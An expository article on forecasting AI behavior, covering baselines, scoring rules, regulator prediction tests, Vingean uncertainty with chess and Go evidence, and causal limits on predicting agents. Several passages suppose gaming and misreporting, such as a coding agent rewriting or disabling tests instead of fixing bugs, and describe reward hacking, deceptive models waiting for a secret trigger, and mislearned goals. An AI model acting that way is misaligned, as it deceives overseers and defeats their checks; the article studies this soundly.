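# Forecasting what a strong AI system will do, and how hard it is to beat a naive prediction

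## What is forecast, and what a naive prediction is

Forecasting the behavior of an AI system, called the target system, means stating before it runs what it will do, such as which move it will make, what answer it will give, or how often it will misbehave. The forecaster may be a person, the target system itself when someone asks it about its own conduct, or a separate program that has learned from earlier test results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which presents the subject as its own research area, lists all three. In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output, such as the label it gives a photograph. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes that use from the scientific one, which is used here and in which a prediction is a claim that events can prove wrong.

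Developers test their systems before release, but the tests cover only a small fraction of the settings in which a system may be used (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026, *Strangers to Themselves*). Long tasks with tools and several parties are especially expensive to stage. Developers have to forecast what the system will do in the settings they haven't tested. A forecast is judged against what one could have predicted without any insight, so most of the evidence compares careful forecasts with naive ones.

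### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose a company gives its bug reports to a coding agent, a language model that can read and edit the company's source code and run commands. A customer reports that the checkout page crashes when the cart holds a gift card. We can try to forecast a single action, such as which file the agent will open first or which command it will run next. We can also forecast the outcome of many actions, such as whether the checkout will work once the agent has finished. Over a month and ten thousand reports, we can forecast the rate of a behavior, such as how often the agent gets a failing test to pass by rewriting the test instead of fixing the bug. Finally, we can forecast how much that rate will change if a manager adds "this must ship tonight" to every report, or if the developer trains the model on another year of code.

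Many purposes don't require predicting each action. People use these systems partly for output they could not have produced themselves, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes forecasting results such as correctness or safety instead of the full course of behavior. In its formal version, the forecaster estimates the probability of a good result directly from the input, without predicting the output.

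A system's average performance doesn't show how predictable its individual results are, though. The same paper imagines six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One car's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's depends on the fog, so a forecaster who knows the road or the weather can tell fairly well which trips will go wrong. Predicting the performance of two more cars requires both facts. For the last two, no simple rule about bends and fog works.

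Forecasts of change are the most demanding, because they concern conditions or a system that nobody has observed yet. Researchers often study the easier case, where behavior changes with the input, by measuring one behavior under many conditions. For example, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each subject of a large multiple-choice exam. They then checked whether a forecast could tell the subjects with high rates from those with low ones.

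### The naive baselines

A naive baseline is a forecast that needs no insight into the target system. The crudest is chance, which gives 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for each of five possible commands. Predicting the most common action is usually much better. If the coding agent starts seven in ten jobs by searching the code, a forecaster who always predicts "search" is right 70% of the time without reading any bug reports. For yes-or-no events, the equivalent is the base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened.

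People also fall back on asking what they would do in the system's place, which works as long as the system wants roughly what they want and knows roughly what they know. When a new model replaces an old one, the obvious naive forecast is that it will show each behavior as often as the old one did. This is the previous-rate baseline, and forecasts of misbehavior made before a release have to beat it. Meteorologists have long used the same idea, which they call persistence. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* lists persistence and climatology (the long-run average) as the references meteorologists use most.

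The most demanding baseline is an informed reader who sees everything except the evidence being tested. For example, to test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its next answer, researchers need a second group who see the first answer without the explanation. Otherwise they may credit the explanation for predictions that people could have made without it.

Blandfort and Pawar's main experiment shows how much this matters. They ran nine behavioral tests on twelve model configurations from six labs and scored forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. When models read a description of the situation and predicted how often they would show the behavior, the correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but this is little evidence of self-knowledge, because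 they did as well (0.28) when they answered the same questions for "capable AI agents in general". Averaging other models' answers about themselves, which is the machine version of asking "what would I do in its place?", gave 0.35. Averaging the other models' measured behavior gave 0.53, without asking the target system anything.

Blandfort and Pawar treat this last figure as a measure of how much behavior the models share, and do not require self-prediction to beat it. Someone who only wants the best available forecast would still need to beat it. They also gave a record of a target model's past rates to both the target itself and an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4. The target reached 0.19 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the record.

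### Scores and skill

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out right. It suits simple yes-or-no forecasts, but it ignores how confident the forecaster was, and for rare events it gives a high score to anyone who always predicts no. If the coding agent rewrites tests in 10% of its jobs, a forecaster who always predicts that it won't will be right 90% of the time but miss every job in which it does.

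Probabilities need a different score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to check weather forecasts, largely because they could not agree on how to measure a good one. The score now named after him is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong gets 1.

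Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. It too is better when lower. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

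If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 1% instead of 10% and it then happens, her penalty is only slightly larger under the Brier score but twice as large under log loss, which has no upper limit. Log loss is therefore the stricter score when the concern is a rare disaster that a forecaster had almost ruled out. Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by giving the probability she believes.

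Even a perfect forecaster can have a Brier score and log loss above zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who knows this probability and always predicts 70% still has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and an expected log loss of 0.61. Randomness in the target system's choices similarly limits how well any forecast of it can score.

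A score by itself does not reveal whether the forecaster knew anything. Skill does, because it sets the forecast against a baseline:

skill = 1 − (loss of the forecast ÷ loss of the baseline)

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse. For the agent that rewrites tests in 10% of its jobs, a baseline that always predicts 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 on jobs where the agent rewrites tests and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 on the rest, so its expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. A forecaster who scores 0.075 has a skill of 1 − 0.075/0.09, or about 17%.

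Even a skill of 17% can be useful when the event is rare. Suppose the forecaster has found one tenth of the jobs in which the agent rewrites tests 47% of the time, against about 6% in all the others, and forecasts those two rates. Her expected score is then about 0.075, which corresponds to a skill of about 17%. A reviewer who checked only that tenth of the jobs would catch nearly half of all the rewritten tests.

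Against a chance forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, the same forecaster has a skill of 70%, so any claim that forecasts of AI behavior are good or bad depends on the baseline. The formula also works with other losses, such as absolute error. If the old model rewrote tests in 4% of jobs and the new one does so in 7%, the previous-rate baseline misses by three percentage points. A forecast of 6% misses by one, so its skill is 67%. Correlations can't be converted to skill as directly, because they ignore whether the forecasts are too high or too low overall. In a single test, a correlation of 0.53 means that the forecast, after the best possible linear rescaling, would remove about 28% of the squared error left by always predicting the average.

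### Naive forecasts outside AI

Experts in other fields have failed to beat naive forecasts, and exchange rates are a famous case. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) compared three leading economic models of the day and several purely statistical methods with a random walk, which forecasts that the rate will stay where it is now. The economic models explained a currency's price by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one of them, trade balances. The test covered the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a trade-weighted basket from November 1976 to June 1981, at horizons of one to twelve months. Meese and Rogoff re-estimated every model each month on the data available by then.

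They gave the economic models the true future values of the money supplies, incomes and other inputs, an advantage that no real forecaster has. Even so, in the main comparison, none of the economic or statistical models had a lower typical error (root mean square error) than the random walk at any horizon. Some variants did slightly better for one currency at one horizon but failed elsewhere. The random walk was not very accurate either. Its typical error for the basket was 1.99% at one month and 8.65% at twelve months, and for the yen it was 3.70% and 18.3%. In a later review of the field, Rogoff noted that the economic models did appear to beat the random walk at horizons over two years.

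The second case is closer to forecasts about individual systems. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers received data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables on each, collected between a child's birth and age nine. They also received six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families, including the child's school grades, material hardship and eviction, and had to predict the same outcomes for other families. Many of the 160 teams that submitted valid entries used machine-learning methods.

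The organizers scored entries by an R² that is a skill score: 1 minus the ratio of the entry's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average of the training data. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables (the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, and an earlier measure of the outcome) did only slightly worse than the best entry and beat many of the others.

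The entries' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them were to the true outcomes, so averaging them helped little. Every team got mostly the same families wrong. These were the families far from the average, such as those whose children had unusually high or low grades and those that were evicted. If forecasts of AI systems fail in the same way, they will look accurate on ordinary behavior but miss the rare behavior that people most want to know about in advance.

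### Proposals to test developers on their forecasts

Some researchers would like to require developers to predict how their models will behave. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Chan describes how a regulator might do this before licensing a risky model. The developer submits the model with its own test results. The regulator then builds new tests of the same general type, but with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer. Working in a monitored room and unable to run the model on the new tests, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each one. If the predictions are right little more than 50% of the time, the developer does not understand how its results carry over to new situations, and the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

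The 50% mark only fits tests that the model passes about half the time. If the model passes nine in ten, a developer who always predicts a pass scores 90% without showing any ability to forecast. Chan's appendix has a better standard, a control group whose members know only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. These people are in the same position as the informed reader described earlier, and a developer who cannot beat them has a problem even if its raw accuracy is high.

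Chan himself raises the main objection to the scheme, which is that a developer unsure how its test results generalize could simply run more tests instead of forecasting their results. That seems right when another test is easy to run. Forecasts are worth making for situations that nobody can stage before release, but then they can't be graded in time.

Alex Turner's *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* (2023) proposed a much stricter test. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Under Turner's rule, the government would give developers prompts such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and they would have to predict the model's next-token probabilities without running it. They could use another AI's help only if they could predict that AI to the same standard. Their average error across the prompts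 would have to stay within a fixed limit. Turner thought that nobody could forecast this precisely without real knowledge of the model's workings, and that companies would start to pay for that knowledge once their products depended on it. He conceded that the test might be too strict, since even a toy model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters was probably too hard to predict this well. But he thought it would be good if the rule stopped everyone from training new frontier models for a long time.

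The objection that weakened Turner's proposal was that success in predicting a model on the cases one can test may not carry over to the cases one fears. Evan Hubinger had already argued this in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023). A model could behave well until it meets a signal that no tester can fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. A commenter on Turner's post gave the example of a deceptive model that imitates web text perfectly while it waits. A developer who was good at predicting web text could predict this model well until it stopped imitating. Another commenter suggested a cruder way to pass the test, with a model that stays incapable and predictable until the prompt contains a secret string. In June 2023 Turner dropped the claim that passing his test would be sufficient for safety and kept it as one test among several. In March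 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of the whole post for the separate reason that he no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training in order to pursue other aims later.

The underlying question in this dispute is whether good prediction proves understanding. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* calls prediction the strongest form of evaluation, but this refers to predictions that follow from a hypothesis about the model's inner mechanism. Hubinger remarked that one can also predict a model by training a similar one and watching what it does, which adds no understanding. Blandfort and Pawar's results support his point for some behaviors. The average behavior of other models correlated with the target model's at 0.89 on reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it, but at −0.09 on one of two tests of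 agents that must keep to a set policy. A developer could therefore do well in a prediction test on reward hacking by studying its competitors' models, but that method would be useless on the policy test.

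## Why a stronger player's moves are harder to predict than its victory

Turner's rule would have required developers to predict a model's output token by token. According to an older argument, nobody can predict a system's choices without error if the system is better than they are at the task. The argument comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it with chess as his main example. The more encouraging half of the argument is that we can often forecast what a stronger system will achieve without knowing how.

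Vinge met the problem as a writer. An author can say that a character is brilliant, but she has to think of the character's brilliant plan herself. Vinge once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's conclusion that writers face this difficulty whenever they imagine an intelligence greater than their own.

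### The argument from Deep Blue

IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. If a club player could always predict Deep Blue's moves, she could play Kasparov as well as Deep Blue did by making the move she predicted on each turn. Since a club player would lose badly to Kasparov, she must sometimes predict Deep Blue's moves wrongly. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

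Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position as the club player. They had built a program that played better than they did, so they could not foresee its moves. But they knew how it chose them and that it would steer towards positions it rated as winning, so they could be fairly sure that it would beat most opponents. Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. An agent that designs its own successor faces it too, because the agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

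In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief about their strength changes only his forecast of who will win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, even if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

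The argument about moves shows that the club player will guess wrong at least once in the positions she would meet, but not how often. She could predict 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves correctly and still lose because her one wrong guess gives away her queen. The argument also doesn't rule out her giving good probabilities for the moves. Yampolskiy (2019), who presents a formal proof that AI is unpredictable, limits his claim in a similar way. He says it is impossible to predict a smarter system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", which leaves room for forecasts that are right most of the time.

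### An unpredictable player can be strong or random

We can't infer who will win from how unsure we are of a player's moves. Arbital shows this with a thought experiment. On each turn of a game against Deep Blue, you write down a probability for each of its legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On any given turn, your forecast is the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to play much worse.

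RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's moves, plays worse than Deep Blue because some blunders look playable to you. Suppose you give these blunders a total probability of 5% on a typical turn. Deep Blue will almost never make them, but RandomBlue will make one on 5% of its turns, so its chance of getting through 40 moves without a blunder is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

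Strictly speaking, your beliefs about the two programs contradict each other. If you could follow every possible line of play to its end and multiply the probabilities along the way, you would get the same forecast of the result for both programs. You would then have to change either your move probabilities or your belief that Deep Blue is stronger. As Arbital notes, you can hold both beliefs only because you lack the computing power to do this calculation.

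If Deep Blue makes a move that you thought unlikely, it must have rated that move above all the others, including the one you expected. The most likely explanation is that the move is better than you realized, so you should expect to do worse in the rest of the game. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably as bad as it looked, because RandomBlue chooses its moves by lottery.

Yudkowsky described a similar imitator of Kasparov in his 2008 post *Expected Creative Surprises*. He wrote that it would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov never would, such as opening by advancing the pawn in front of his king's knight two squares. Some readers objected, and one replied that if Yudkowsky was certain Kasparov would never open that way, he should give the move a probability of zero, and then the imitator would never make it either. This is right about moves the forecaster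 knows are bad, but the imitator can still make blunders that she doesn't recognize, and those are enough to lose games.

Another reader pointed out that we also can't predict the moves of someone who plays completely at random, but we can predict that he will lose. So we expect Deep Blue to win because we know its goal and have seen that it is good at achieving it, not because its moves are unpredictable.

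### Options nobody has thought of

In chess, even a beginner can list the legal moves. If there are 20, she can give each a probability of 5%, and she won't have ruled out any move that gets played. Outside games, nobody can write such a list. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) introduced the term "cognitively uncontainable" for an agent whose possible strategies we can't all hold in our minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, because she can't imagine every strategy it might use there. In the wider world she can contain it easily, because she knows that it won't knock over the pieces.

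A program less capable than we are can still surprise us if it searches among options that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. Conversely, in a small enough domain, being smarter gives a player no advantage. For example, anyone who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player.

Moves are even harder to predict when the agent knows facts that we don't. Yudkowsky's example is a person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces. But he wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because he wouldn't know the physics that makes it work, so he could see the winning option and still give it almost no probability.

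A forecaster who leaves an option off her list has in effect given it a probability of zero, and if it happens, her log loss is infinite. She can protect her score by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but that doesn't help her prepare for the option she missed. She also can't conclude that a system will fail because she has blocked every route she can think of. Suppose the company from the earlier example stops its coding agent from editing test files. The agent might still get past a failing test by changing a setting so that the test no longer runs.

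Chess offers some evidence that a superhuman player's strategies need not be alien to humans. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, looks at what people learned from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and surpassed all humans. Players now advance the pawn on the edge of the king's side somewhat more often, and they are a little more willing to sacrifice pawns to restrict an opponent's pieces. AlphaZero revealed no shortcut to victory and no attack that can't be defended against. However, everyone knows all the rules of chess, so a player can't win by using facts about the game that its opponent doesn't know. This evidence may therefore not carry over to chemistry or computer security.

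### Forecasting the winner

Chess ratings let us put numbers on the claim about results. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If one player's rating is *d* points higher, the formula is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76. At 400 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, and at 800 points it is 1/(1 + 10⁻²), or about 0.99. Since a draw counts as half a point, a score of 0.99 means that the stronger player wins at least 98% of her games.

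*A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) puts the chess engine Stockfish 16 at 3544 and a world-championship player at about 2800. The Elo formula then gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.986. That figure is rough, because ratings earned against different groups of opponents aren't very comparable. For example, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of its chess networks earned a rating of 2299 on the website Lichess in games mostly against other programs, and 2895 in games against humans only.

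Anyone who has the two ratings can make this forecast, so it is itself a naive baseline. At a gap of 800 points, its error is so small that a better forecaster could improve on it only slightly. When the players are equally strong, the formula gives 0.5, which favors neither player, and their individual moves may be easier to forecast than the result.

The formula also assumes an ordinary game from the standard starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that even superhuman play doesn't make up for a missing queen. A forecast that the stronger side will win must account for what each side starts with.

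### Forecasting the next move

We can try to predict a strong engine's move by naming the move we would play ourselves. Researchers have measured how well this works many times, though usually for other reasons. They take positions from human games and count how often the human played the move that the engine ranks first. In each of those cases, the human would have predicted the engine correctly by naming her own move.

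Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, did this with tournament games from 2006 to 2009 and Rybka 3, the top-rated engine of that time, searching at least 13 ply ahead (a ply is one move by one player). They left out the first eight turns of every game and positions in which one side was ahead by more than three pawns. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared amateurs' games on Lichess with Stockfish at various search depths. They also compared engines with each other, including Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The University at Buffalo's course notes, *CSE702 Week 2+*, give a recent figure for the 2024 Chess Olympiad.

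| Forecast | Engine | Share correct | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random legal move (about 30 per position) | any | about 3% | calculation |
| Own move, Lichess rating 1100 | Stockfish, depth 15 | about 36% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Own move, Lichess rating 1900 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 41% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
| Own move, tournament rating 1600 | Rybka 3, depth 13 | 43% | Regan and Haworth |
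| Own move, tournament rating 2000 | Rybka 3, depth 13 | 46% | Regan and Haworth |
| Own move, tournament rating 2500 | Rybka 3, depth 13 | 53% | Regan and Haworth |
| Own move, tournament rating 2700 | Rybka 3, depth 13 | 56% | Regan and Haworth |
| Own move, average rating 2770 | Stockfish 16 | 65% | University at Buffalo |
| Move of the strongest Leela version tested | Stockfish, depth 15 | 47% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |
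| Move of Stockfish at depth 11 | Stockfish, depth 15 | 69% | McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg |

The rows come from different engines and games, and Lichess ratings are not on the same scale as tournament ratings, so small differences between studies mean little. The players were also trying to win under time limits, not to predict an engine's moves. They might have predicted better with more time and some knowledge of how engines play.

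Even so, "the move I would play" is a strong baseline. A good club player rated 1600 matches the engine's move 43% of the time, about thirteen times as often as a random guess. Because she knows the goal, she can dismiss most of the 30 legal moves as useless for winning, and the engine's choice is usually among the few that remain. So knowing a system's goal helps us forecast its actions as well as its results. But if errors were independent, a forecaster who is right 56% of the time would predict a whole game of 40 moves only about once in ten billion games.

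Greater strength doesn't make a player's moves much easier to predict, since the match rate rises by only 13 percentage points between ratings of 1600 and 2700. Regan and Haworth rate Rybka at about 2650 to 2700 at this depth, so the best players in their sample were roughly its equals, and weakness can't explain why they still chose a different move 44% of the time. Often there are several good moves, and when five are about equally good, Regan and Haworth expect each to be played about 20% of the time. A forecaster who picks the wrong one of the five gets the prediction wrong, even though the move she picked would have been about as good to play.

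McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison of chess engines supports this explanation. They trained the Maia networks on human games to predict the moves of players at a given rating. The version for players rated 1900 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 15 in 46% of positions. The strongest version of Leela, which played far better chess than Maia, matched Stockfish in 47%.

The same data contradict a simple reading of Vingean uncertainty. Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle says that we become less sure of a chess program's next move as we become more confident of its power. The Maia version for players rated 1100 can stand in for a weak forecaster. Its predictions matched Stockfish's moves 43% of the time when Stockfish looked one ply ahead and 42% of the time when it looked fifteen ply ahead. With Leela, the match rate rose from 32% for the weakest version to 57% for the strongest.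 Early versions of Leela play almost at random, which makes them hard for anyone to predict. Maia's design is also based on Leela's, which may explain some of the agreement with the strongest versions. Still, a stronger program's moves weren't generally harder to guess. Vinge's argument requires only that the weak forecaster miss some moves that matter, and a match rate doesn't show which moves it missed.

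### Playing the predicted move

Vinge's argument suggests the experiment of training a forecaster on a strong player's choices and then having it play the moves it predicts. Ruoss and colleagues did this with Stockfish 16. For positions from 10 million Lichess games, they had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained networks to predict these results from the position, without looking ahead.

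In tests with a small network, a version that learned to name Stockfish's top move was right 56.7% of the time. Another version learned to estimate the winning chances Stockfish gave each move, then chose the move with the highest estimate. It was right 63.0% of the time, at least partly because it had about thirty times as much training data. The club player's moves matched Rybka's in 43% of positions, so the second network failed to match the engine about 35% less often (37 times in every hundred moves instead of 57). This is only a rough measure of skill, since the engines and the positions were different.

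In a tournament, the largest network reached a rating of 2299, and the version of Stockfish it had learned from reached 2711. By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 0.91 points per game against the network. The network still played at grandmaster level against humans in fast games on Lichess. It had learned enough about Stockfish's choices to beat nearly everyone except Stockfish and other top engines.

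The share of moves that a forecaster gets right is a poor guide to how well it would play, because its strength depends on how much its wrong choices would weaken its position. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports both move accuracy and playing strength for several networks that learned from Stockfish. Two of them matched 22% and 29% of Stockfish's moves but had nearly the same rating, at 1075 and 1078. A third matched 40% and was rated 1521. A fourth, which also learned to predict the moves that would follow, matched about 41% and was rated about 200 points higher than the third.

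Ruoss and colleagues also found a case where their network played poorly even though nearly all its forecasts were good. In an overwhelming position, many moves lead to a win, and the network gave all of them the highest value. It had no memory of its previous moves, so it could begin one winning plan, switch to another on the next turn, and sometimes end up drawing or even losing. For games against people and bots, the researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves whenever all five had a winning chance above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

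A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* had predicted this weakness. She thought an imitator that sampled each move separately would play worse because a move serving one plan might undo a move serving another. Someone answered that most chess engines play very well without carrying a plan from one move to the next. But an engine that looks ahead can work out the route to checkmate again on every turn, which a forecaster that can only identify good moves cannot do.

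### Move 37

The most famous surprising move by a machine came in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo by first training it on thousands of expert games to learn how humans play, then having it improve by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations using two neural networks, a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that predicted the winner.

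AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol startled spectators. Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that AlphaGo's policy network put the probability that a human would choose it at about one in 10,000. A forecaster who used that number to predict AlphaGo's move would have had a log loss of 9.2, compared with 0.69 for giving the move a 50% chance. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo "was merely a machine" until he saw the move.

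Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, explains how AlphaGo could choose move 37 even though its own network gave a very low probability that a human would play it. The search starts from that probability but also estimates how good each move is, using the value network and fast simulated games. The estimated value of move 37 must have been very high to outweigh its low probability. Bailey adds that the search samples moves at random, so it is unclear whether the same program would have played the move a second time.

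The figure of one in 10,000 measures how far the move was from human habits, not how likely AlphaGo was to play it. One move doesn't show how often such surprises happen, but it does show that guessing what an expert would do can fail badly on a single move, even when the expert's habits come from thousands of games. A spectator who trusted AlphaGo's strength had good reason to see the move as bad news for Lee, and AlphaGo did win the game.

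### When the argument doesn't apply

Vinge's argument is weakest where the player being predicted has little choice. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared the winning chances after the best and second-best moves in each position. The larger the difference, the more often their models and the chess engine Leela predicted the human's move. Often the only good move is also an obvious one, such as taking back a piece. In a simple closed game, the forecaster may know the best move in every position, in which case no opponent can be both better than she is and unpredictable. Many of an AI agent's actions are probably just as easy to predict. For example, a coding agent has to open a file before editing it.

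The forecaster may also have more time or better tools than the target. One reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle asked why we couldn't work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper to predict every move. In principle we could, and Arbital's version of the rule allows for this because it covers only prediction "without machine aid". Someone who finished the calculation could also play as well as Deep Blue if her opponent was willing to wait, so she would no longer be the weaker player. In practice, people do this by running a copy of the system, but that method has its own limits.

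Regan estimates that chess players who have three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move play about 575 rating points worse than they do at normal tournament speed. A master rated 2200 with tournament time to think is therefore about as strong as a player rated 2775 playing at the faster speed, so she can forecast that player's moves without a disadvantage in ability. Someone who studies an AI agent's likely behavior for weeks before release has a similar time advantage over an agent that acts within seconds, at least for situations that she thinks of studying.

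The most serious objection is to the argument's other half, the claim that we can forecast the result, because it assumes that we know the system's goal. We know Deep Blue's because its programmers wrote down how it should value positions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that this assumption begs the question for modern AI systems. If a system's "goal" is only a summary of what it tends to do, we have to predict its behavior before we can state the goal. If the system learned its goal in training, that goal may differ from the one we intended. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Out in the world, with access to red paint, it may start painting floors because it had learned to like red floors. Writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they consider that a fantasy for the kinds of systems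 that are now most capable.

Arbital answers that we can sometimes infer the goal. If we can briefly describe what an agent's past actions have led to, we may guess that it is aiming for that outcome and expect more of the same. We can also sometimes forecast part of an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, whatever the power was for. Similarly, we might expect a capable agent to gather resources that are useful for almost any purpose. This forecast is much vaguer than "Deep Blue will win", because it leaves out what the agent will do with the resources.

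The company forecasts that the checkout page will work because it believes the coding agent aims to fix the bug and is good enough to do so. If training has instead taught the agent to make the tests pass, a more capable agent may make the forecast less accurate, because it will find more ways to pass the tests without fixing anything. The company can check which goal better fits the agent's past jobs, but in most of those jobs, fixing the bug was also the way to make the tests pass.

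## How much past behavior reveals about choices in new situations

An agent chooses actions based on what it expects them to lead to. Even if the company knew what its coding agent was aiming for, the agent's past choices wouldn't fully reveal those expectations. This problem would remain for a forecaster of unlimited ability, unlike Vingean uncertainty, which arises because the agent is more capable than the forecaster. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behavior in one environment lets us rule out a choice in another only under strict conditions.

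### Predicting from beliefs and goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one familiar way of predicting behavior the "intentional stance." We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Someone who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can still expect it to capture an undefended queen. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that the computer counts as an intentional system if treating it as though it had beliefs lets us predict its behavior, whether or not it really has them.

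Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us guess how bears will behave as the climate changes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers it increasingly useful to describe AI agents in terms of beliefs and goals, and notes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also shows why we need to know an agent's beliefs as well as its goal. A drone whose only goal is to deliver a pizza will set it down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the customer's address.

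The intentional stance is most useful under distribution shift, when the situations we want to forecast differ from those in which we observed the system. In familiar situations we hardly need it, because we can expect the system to do what it did before.

### Causal models and grounding

Bellot and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a structural causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from some of the others and from hidden random factors. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value. Levine uses smoke to illustrate how intervening differs from observing. Seeing smoke is evidence of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine doesn't make a fire more likely.

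The agent's model includes the inputs it sees, its decision, and a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how well things turned out. The agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. Bellot and colleagues assume only that the system behaves as if it had such a model, which need not exist as a separate part of the system.

An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each possible decision there. This is a reasonable assumption for a system that learned there by trial and error. But grounding doesn't determine what the agent expects anywhere else, so two agents grounded in the same environment can expect different results in a new one.

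The forecaster in this theory knows what the agent is trying to maximize and has unlimited data on what happened after every decision in the old environment, but she can't look inside the agent.

### Two models that fit the same record

The paper's main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called here the tablet and the injection. The outcome also depends on the patient's blood pressure, recorded as *Z* = 0 or *Z* = 1. The AI's goal is to cure as many patients as possible, and it chooses one treatment for all of them. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to *Z* = 1. The AI is told about the drug, and the task is to predict which treatment it will choose.

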